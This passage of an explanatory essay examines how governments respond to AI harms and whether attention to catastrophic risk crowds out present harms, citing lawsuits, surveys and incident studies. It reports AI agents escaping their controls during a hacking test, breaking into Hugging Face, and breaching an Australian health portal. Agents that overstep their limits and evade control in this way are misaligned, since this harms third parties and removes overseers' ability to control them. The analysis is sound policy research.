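| Became public | October 2024 and August 2025 | By mid-August 2026 | Late September 2026 | By 11 November 2026 |
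| Who attributed it to AI | Parents, in lawsuits | OpenAI | OpenAI, then the prime minister | Not in question, as the cars had no driver |
| First official action | Texas investigation, December 2024 | Attorneys general demanded answers, August 2026 | Government review, September 2026 | Freeway ban, 11 November 2026 |
| Law | New York, May 2025; California, October 2025 | California sued under existing laws, 16 November 2026 | AI safety law planned for 2027 | State used existing powers |

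### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and his death became national news. In January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. New York passed a similar but narrower law in May.

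Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, when the California bill had already passed the state senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. Setzer's case could have prompted both states to begin work on their laws. Raine's case came too late for that, but it probably made the California bill harder to oppose.

Publicity about the deaths didn't determine which bill became law. On the day Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots.

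Legislators would probably have done something about children and technology even without these deaths. California had been passing laws on children's online safety for years, and the Texas investigation of Character.AI also covered Reddit, Instagram and Discord. But attributing the deaths to AI affected what kind of law they passed. California prosecutors can charge a person who deliberately encourages someone to die by suicide, but they can't charge a chatbot, so the parents' claims exposed a gap in the law. The claims remain in dispute, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

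A later lawsuit shows how officials can attach an older policy concern to a new event. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of concealing serious risks, including risks to children. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes the case as the first of its kind by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, among other changes. American law has restricted that kind of data collection by websites since the 1990s.

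### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

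The direct harm was fairly small, but officials reacted quickly. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, demanded answers from OpenAI (Office of Attorney General Sunday, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September. He sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

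Officials would surely have responded if human employees had done this, because breaking into another company's computers is a crime. They could have prosecuted the employees, and might have left the matter to the police. Bonta's case instead depends on how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the problem affects "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

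Both sides say that AI agents carried out the break-in. They disagree about whether it resulted from one company's negligence or from a problem the whole industry faces. OpenAI's claim that the problem is industry-wide could help the company in court, but it also supports regulating every major AI company.

California based the suit on its existing Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance rules, neither of which is specific to AI. It also already had a law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments. This gave him an unusual connection to the company, and ignoring the break-in would have been embarrassing.

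OpenAI's handling of the investigation may have added to its troubles. The complaint says it answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, as Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be

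80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which would hardly trouble OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting each misled customer. But the orders that California wants, which would force OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, probably matter more than the money.

### An email to Services Australia

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents released in parliament to show how slowly the Australian government learned of a breach of its Medicare statistics portal. An OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

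Within about a week, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Messages between government staff show they worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese calls the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had found no evidence that its agent saw patients' records. Officials would have repaired the portal whoever had broken into it, but they probably wouldn't have taken the case to the United Nations if a student had found the same weakness. The breach seems to have been what Slovic called a signal, an event that people take as a warning of further harm.

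News reports differ on how much policy OpenAI's data breach in Australia produced. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the planned regulator as a response to the breach. Information Age says only that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for the AI safety law it plans for 2027. Pearlman's September headline, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), also treats the push as already under way. The view that the breach added to existing plans is more convincing, because Australia had begun work on AI guardrails after its 2023 consultation.

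The breach probably had more influence on what the law will contain. By late September, the new laws might require AI companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations that its review made in November. One addresses the delay by asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review also proposed options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The blog's headline overstates the reporting recommendation, because the government could still decide against mandatory reporting.

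### Waymo and the closed freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

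The ban came while Waymo was reporting a very good safety record. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

That figure doesn't show that the ban was a mistake. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of those miles were on city streets. An average over all driving is also weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed road, where a mistake could kill a construction worker. Waymo did the analysis itself, though a gap that large would remain even with a fair amount of error.

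If several human drivers had ignored a freeway closure, the police would have fined each of them, and California would not have banned human drivers from the freeway. The involvement of AI clearly changed the response here, and with good reason, because several cars making the same kind of mistake suggests a fault in the software they share. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which still had no fix.

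If Waymo's safety advantage on city streets also holds on freeways, the ban could still lead to more deaths by keeping passengers in cars with human drivers long after Waymo has fixed the problem.

No new law followed in the three weeks after the ban. California didn't need one because it already had the power to restrict driverless cars, and it had suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023. That existing power may be why it acted much faster than it did against OpenAI. An agency that has issued a permit can restrict it in a day, while an attorney general must investigate and go to court.

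### How often does anyone respond?

Famous cases like these can't show how often officials respond to AI harms, because the response is part of what made them famous. To measure this, researchers need a list of incidents compiled without regard to what happened next.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, came closest to answering this question by analysing all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors had tagged a "response" to 48 of them, or 5 percent. The database defines a response as a public acknowledgement from an organisation that developed or used the system, such as a statement about what went wrong, so a response doesn't have to involve a government.

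Even the 5 percent is too high by that definition. The researchers read the 163 news reports tagged as responses and found only five that contained an official statement a company had volunteered. In one, Microsoft explained in a blog post how its chatbot Tay came to post racist messages. Other reports quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame the user or another company. Many described what victims, parents or legislators had done.

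The count could also be too low, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and the database's volunteers might miss a company's apology. Among incidents added since tagging began, 5.8 percent have a tagged response. The figures therefore don't measure how often governments act, but editors found no public acknowledgement of most recorded incidents.

Incidents were less likely to draw a response when everyone knew which company was responsible, contrary to what the researchers expected. Incidents in which one known organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45 percent of the total but only 33 percent of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had developed or used the AI made up 9.4 percent of the total but 29 percent of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes.

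The best-documented example began at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023, when students reported that someone had circulated fake nude images of girls at the school. Police never recovered the images. Parents organised, one student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and state legislators promised a new law. Two members of Congress also reintroduced an earlier bill against such images.

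Richards and colleagues think people mobilised because the victims had no legal remedy. This fits the chatbot cases, where the parents' claims also exposed a gap in the law. But the victims in both were children with determined parents, which may matter as much as the gap. With so few incidents, the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

Some serious harms get almost no response. In Chicago, prosecutors charged a Black man with murder partly on the basis of recordings from ShotSpotter, a system that uses AI to locate gunfire. He spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. The researchers found no response from the company or the police in the database. His case appears to have changed nothing at the time, and Chicago kept using the system until 2024, when a mayor who had campaigned against it let the contract end.

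Richards and colleagues found only one response to incidents in which a government agency used another organisation's AI and harmed the public. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The database's volunteers may have missed other responses, but governments have an obvious reason to be slower when their own system is at fault. Australia took less than two months to review a breach that exposed no known patient records and to announce plans for a regulator. By late November, the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings on the school strike in Minab.

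## Does attention to one AI risk reduce attention to others?

Crowding out occurs when one risk loses attention or resources because another gains them. For example, an attorney general's office that spends the autumn suing OpenAI over runaway agents has fewer lawyers to investigate biased hiring software. People who study AI's present harms and people who fear an AI catastrophe accuse each other of causing crowding out.

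In May 2023, many AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics replied that such talk distracts from bias, misinformation and job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of Nature, who urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that many AI ethics researchers think the people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students, getting allies into influential jobs and shaping how governments respond. Some of the people worried about extinction deny that this imbalance exists.

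The opposite complaint is that present harms distract from catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, has complained that smaller modern issues derailed the effort to prevent this. On this view, money and talent go into fixing today's products instead of controlling far more capable systems. Some people also think that quarrels over bias gave "AI safety" a partisan image in Washington, which made officials less willing to hear about catastrophe. Such reputational damage could happen even if officials had unlimited time.

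### What each claim assumes

The claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms needs four premises:

1. The attention, time or money available for AI risks is fixed, or nearly so.
2. Talk of extinction uses some of it.
3. Present harms would otherwise have received that share.
4. Measures against extinction do little about present harms, so they don't make up for the loss.

The reverse claim needs the same premises with extinction and present harms swapped.

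Attention is finite, as people often point out in defense of the first premise, but that isn't enough to establish it, because AI can take attention from other subjects. For example, when the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues tripled in Navigator's polls, other issues presumably lost ground, but no AI risk had to lose attention.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the policy measure. Removing biased material from a model's training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but mandatory incident reporting, which Australia is considering, could help with both kinds of risk. A halt to building more capable systems would prevent some future job losses too, but would leave today's biased hiring tools in use.

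### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes the public less concerned about present harms. It reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

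Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, the second's were about AI's present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated various outcomes that AI might cause. The February study asked how capable AI was of causing each one. The researchers realised this question mixed likelihood with impact, so the May study instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June study asked all three questions.

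The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed the ratings. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjusted P values allow for the large number of tests. A value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
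| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
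| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In February they made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because one frightening story about AI makes others easier to believe.

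The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. If the distraction argument is right, we would expect such a fall, because someone who has just read about extinction may think biased software is as common as ever but matters less. The fall didn't recur in June, when the published figures imply a 95 percent interval of about −0.2 to 0.4. The average of the two results is a fall of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Participants in the May study rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in the June study rated all of them.

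Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring tool. If many people gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, the impact question would be a poor measure of their priorities.

The experiments could also show whether reading about present harms makes people less concerned about catastrophe, because one group read only about present harms and participants rated existential risks too. The article doesn't estimate that effect, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so others could. The effect can't be inferred from the other result, because the two kinds of story could work differently. A story about extinction may remind people that AI is dangerous in general, while a story about biased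 hiring may suggest that AI's problems are ordinary ones that existing laws can handle.

Even a clear answer in both directions would concern only what people think shortly after reading a few headlines. Participants could give every risk a ten, but a legislature has a limited number of sitting days, and a funder can't spend the same million dollars on two projects. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

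### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists have studied the same question for other threats. In work going back to 1997, Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Some researchers found support for this after the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much bigger test of the idea.

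Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). After three months of lockdown, 55 percent considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

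But people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million UK tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the United States shared 80 percent less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread that spring. Sharing recovered briefly during the autumn's wildfires. Competition for attention may not explain the whole fall, because lockdowns also stopped the street protests that had kept climate change in the news.

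In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but they didn't worry less about climate change. The team, which included Weber, who proposed the original hypothesis, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

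Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are closer to measuring worry, while the critics' complaint is mainly about attention. Talk of extinction could take up airtime and committee hours without making anyone less worried about bias. But if bias gets less attention, concern about it might also fall in the long run. Psychologists at the University of Colorado Boulder (2020) found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing.

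Other tests gave mixed results, according to a review in Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), *Beyond the finite pool of worry*. Concern about climate change fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. In one experiment, messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression led to less support for climate policy than messages about climate alone. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Fifty-two percent said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49 percent were rather or very worried about suffering from weather linked to climate change within three years. There was no comparable figure from before the war, so this worry may have been higher then, but the war clearly hadn't used up people's capacity to worry about climate change.

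The comparison with AI is inexact because a virus and a warming climate are separate problems, handled mostly by different ministries. Two AI risks involve the same technology and often the same companies, so news about one could easily remind people of the other. They may also compete more directly for officials' time, because the same small group often handles both.

### Summits, laws and grants

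Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of the claim about institutions in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms of general-purpose AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They argue that two influential international efforts, Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes rather than on these harms. They call this mismatch a "visibility gap" and attribute it to private interests, geopolitics and the power of those who set the agenda.

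Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are right about the summit's emphasis, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. But a gap between what academics write about and what a summit discusses doesn't show that one subject displaced another. Showing that would take evidence that present harms received more attention before the summit, or good reason to think they would have received more without it. The researchers measured what academic papers covered, but not how governments' attention changed over time. The British organisers said they had left bias and misinformation to existing international processes and national policy. If that work continued as before, the summit added attention to catastrophe without taking any from present harms.

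Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess each premise of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction from AI distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't yet exist. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

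They note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT probably caused both the boom and the fear. They reply to critics who are suspicious of AI executives' warnings that many academics and politicians signed the extinction statement too, and that executives in industries such as tobacco have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. This reply is weaker than it looks, because critics are suspicious of AI executives for emphasising a danger from their own product, which tobacco executives did not do. These critics suspect the danger is distant enough to cost the companies nothing now.

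Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, for example, Google took a Gemini feature offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which the company's chief executive called "unacceptable". They concede that companies could distract people by talking abstractly about future systems while dismissing current harms. They also point out that Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

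These examples count against the idea that concern about catastrophic risk dominates lawmaking. But legislators and their staff can spend months on a bill that is later vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues accept that "some" distraction and some trade-offs are possible, and reject only the stronger claim. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though they set out their arguments openly enough for readers to judge.

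A check that Grunewald made in 2023 found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown after the risk of extinction from AI became a major topic, and that funders were still supporting organisations working on present harms. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms.

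These figures make a collapse in funding for AI ethics very unlikely, at least in 2023, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT made people more interested in every kind of AI risk, so funding for work on present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations also take months to approve grants, so the August awards may reflect decisions made before the extinction statement. Funding for work on extinction doesn't take money from work on bias, however, if the donor cares only about extinction.

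There is much less evidence for the reverse claim, that attention to present harms draws institutions away from catastrophic risks. Campaigners have a reason to choose present harms, since messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. But nobody seems to have measured whether that choice takes money or official time away from work on catastrophe.

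### Counting hours instead of opinions

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) weigh Hoes and Gilardi's experiments against the visibility-gap argument and conclude that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question. Answering it would require several years of records showing how these scarce resources were divided among types of risk.

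Congressional hearings are one possible source. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a researcher analysed six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The aim was to study the industry's influence, but others could use the same kind of record to time how long each risk was discussed. With enough hearings, they could adapt the method that Schiff used to compare Congress and the public:

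P(t) = a + b × P(t − 1) + c × X(t − 1) + d × E(t) + u(t)

P(t) is the number of hours spent on present harms in month t, X(t − 1) is the number spent on catastrophic risks the month before, E(t) stands for events such as lawsuits and breaches, and u(t) is everything else. If c were −0.5, each extra hour on catastrophic risks would be followed by half an hour less on present harms the next month. If c were above zero, more time on catastrophic risks would tend to be followed by more time on present harms. Swapping P and X would test whether attention to present harms reduces attention to catastrophic risks.

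Researchers should measure attention in hours rather than shares, because a topic's share can fall while its hours rise. Suppose a committee spends 15 of its 20 hours on AI discussing present harms one year, and 20 of 40 the next. The share spent on present harms falls from 75 to 50 percent, even though they get five more hours. A negative c wouldn't prove crowding out either, since a committee that has just passed a law on deepfakes may have good reason to move on to other risks.

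A sudden event would give a cleaner test. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was unrelated to biased hiring or chatbots for children, and some attorneys general investigated OpenAI over it while others didn't. If the two groups had made similar progress on their other AI cases before July, and the offices that investigated OpenAI then fell behind, crowding out would be a likely explanation.

The largest existing dataset comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which examined 684 federal laws, proposals and other documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The study used a language model's classifications to measure how many documents mentioned each of 24 risks and how many of those went into detail. Security and the reliability of AI systems received more attention than most social and economic harms. Few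 documents mentioned environmental damage or the danger of many AI agents interacting. Federal documents thus neglect both some present harms and some risks from more advanced systems, which is hard to explain if attention to one kind of risk has simply replaced attention to the other.

Hung and colleagues analyzed the whole period together, so their results can't show whether attention to one risk fell as attention to another rose. Comparing documents from before and after May 2023 would be a useful start. But members of Congress can propose many bills without giving much time to each, so the number of documents is a poor measure of how limited time and money are divided. Regulators' staff hours and foundations' rejected applications would be better measures, especially if a foundation recorded that it rejected a good project on one AI risk because it had already spent the money on another.

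## Does the attention reach the gravest risks of advanced AI?

Even if attention to one AI risk takes nothing from the others, most attention could still go to the wrong risks. People judge which risks deserve attention by two standards, expected severity (how much harm each risk is likely to do over the coming years) and how much harm AI has already done.

### Expected harm and documented harm

People who fear a catastrophe generally favour judging risks by expected severity, as risk managers do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to weigh each risk's impact by its likelihood.

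Suppose a faulty product kills 100 people a year, and there is a probability p that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon that kills a million people within five years. The expected deaths over those five years are

product: 5 × 100 = 500

weapon: p × 1,000,000

The two are equally serious if p is 0.05 percent. At 1 percent, the weapon is 20 times as serious as the product, and at 0.005 percent it is a tenth as serious. Nobody can work out p from past cases, because there haven't been any.

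That uncertainty is a good reason to rely on documented harm instead, as many researchers who study AI's present harms prefer to do. Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that preventing harm requires knowing how it happens in practice rather than in theory. Hoffmann used more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

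In three of the six mechanisms, someone intends the harm, by building a harmful system, misusing an ordinary one or attacking one. In the other three, the system fails, the people supervising it fail, or it works as designed in a setting that doesn't suit it. Starbucks, for example, used software that matched staff shifts to expected customer numbers. The software did what Starbucks wanted, but workers' hours and pay became unpredictable. Failures of the AI system were the most common mechanism and played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents.

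Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far had little to do with how capable a model is, and that laws aimed at the models trained with the most computing power will miss many dangerous uses of simpler systems. The point about laws is convincing, since many of the examples involve software with a single purpose. The claim about capability needs more evidence. Hoffmann didn't calculate a correlation, and simple systems may cause more recorded incidents because more people have used them for longer. Bicycles injure more people each year than nuclear reactors do, but that is no reason to inspect reactors less. Hoffmann was also writing nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a simple system such as shift-scheduling software could not have carried out that attack.

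### What 272 experts expected

The most detailed recent evidence on expected severity is Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

Each expert rated up to 24 risks, skipping those outside their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" measures. They also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The table shows the five risks with the highest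 average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95 percent interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures | Share of experts choosing it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
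| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | Not in the top five |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with that category but also includes mass harm that nobody intended. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate category, which 22.1 percent of the experts chose as a top concern.

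The order of the five means little, because their average severity differs by only 0.05 points. The experts' top concerns also varied widely. Just over a quarter of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, about twice the 12.5 percent expected if everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random. Only about five percentage points separated the most-chosen risk from the fifth, a gap that chance could easily produce in a survey of this size.

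The probabilities are alarming, but "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or a political disaster such as lasting authoritarian rule. The 21 percent estimate covers any of these outcomes, not only mass deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes may not be equally bad and that experts may have had different ones in mind.

The averages also hide wide disagreement. If half the experts gave a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and the other half gave it 41 percent, the average would be 21 percent, although nobody believed that figure. The intervals in the table show the uncertainty about the average, not how far apart the experts' answers were. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment (AI pursuing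 goals that conflict with people's), dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. On misalignment, some argued that AI has no real goals of its own, while others thought a disaster was unlikely but would unfold very quickly if it happened.

The experts may also have been too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and in earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists often rated extreme outcomes much more likely than forecasters with good track records did. But the survey ended eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have changed the minds of some who doubted that AI systems could escape human control. The survey shows that many informed people take these risks seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely each risk is.

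### The news, the incidents and the laws

The MIT AI Risk Repository divides AI risks into seven broad areas and 24 narrower ones. Researchers have used this scheme to classify the experts' risks, recorded incidents, news coverage and laws. Hoffmann's six mechanisms don't fit the scheme, because a system can fail, or someone can misuse it, in any of the seven areas.

The incident figures in the next table come mainly from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to sort the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The news figures come from Allaham and colleagues, who calculated how many of the articles about AI's negative effects mentioned each type of risk. The table gives their American figures, for January 2022 to October 2024, because most of the laws in the last column are American. An article could count under several types.

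The last column comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, proposals and other documents in the AGORA collection as of March 2026. It identifies the five most and five least covered of the 24 risks. The table leaves out one of the most covered, "governance failure", because the initiative's researchers warned that the model didn't interpret that category well enough.

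An asterisk means that the entry covers only part of its row's type of risk. A dash means either that there is no figure or that no risk of that type was among the experts' five most severe or among those the law covers most or least.

| Type of risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Recorded incidents | American news articles | Laws and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Weapons and cyberattacks 21%* | Most common (35%) | 31% | – |
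| Unsafe or unreliable systems | Dangerous capabilities 21.5%* | Second (22%) | 20% | Reliability and transparency among the most covered, interacting AI agents among the least* |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Power centralisation 18%, competitive dynamics 17%* | At most three a year | 37% | Power centralisation, environmental harm and the devaluing of human work among the least covered* |
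| Misinformation | False information 13%* | Fourth in an earlier count | 20% | – |
| Discrimination and toxic content | – | Third in an earlier count | 20% | – |
| Privacy and security | – | – | One of the two lowest | Among the most covered |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | – | – | One of the two lowest | – |

Malicious use and unsafe systems both worry the experts and get a good deal of news coverage, but each category includes very different harms. News reports about a voice-cloning scam and about a plot to make a biological weapon would both count as coverage of malicious use. In the incident tracker, 329 of the 426 cases of malicious use were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and very few were cyberattacks. Most incidents involving unsafe systems concerned AI that didn't work well enough.

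Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning American outlets published very few articles about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. On safety, these outlets wrote mostly about unreliable systems and weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI escaping control or wiping out humanity. Priorities also differed between countries, with social, economic and environmental harm appearing in 45 percent of the South African articles and 25 percent of the Israeli ones.

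The clearest gap is power centralisation. The experts rated it among the most severe risks, and it was their second most common concern, but the AGORA documents rarely address it and the incident database contains almost no examples. News coverage of it is harder to judge because the 37 percent figure for social and economic harm also includes articles about jobs and energy use.

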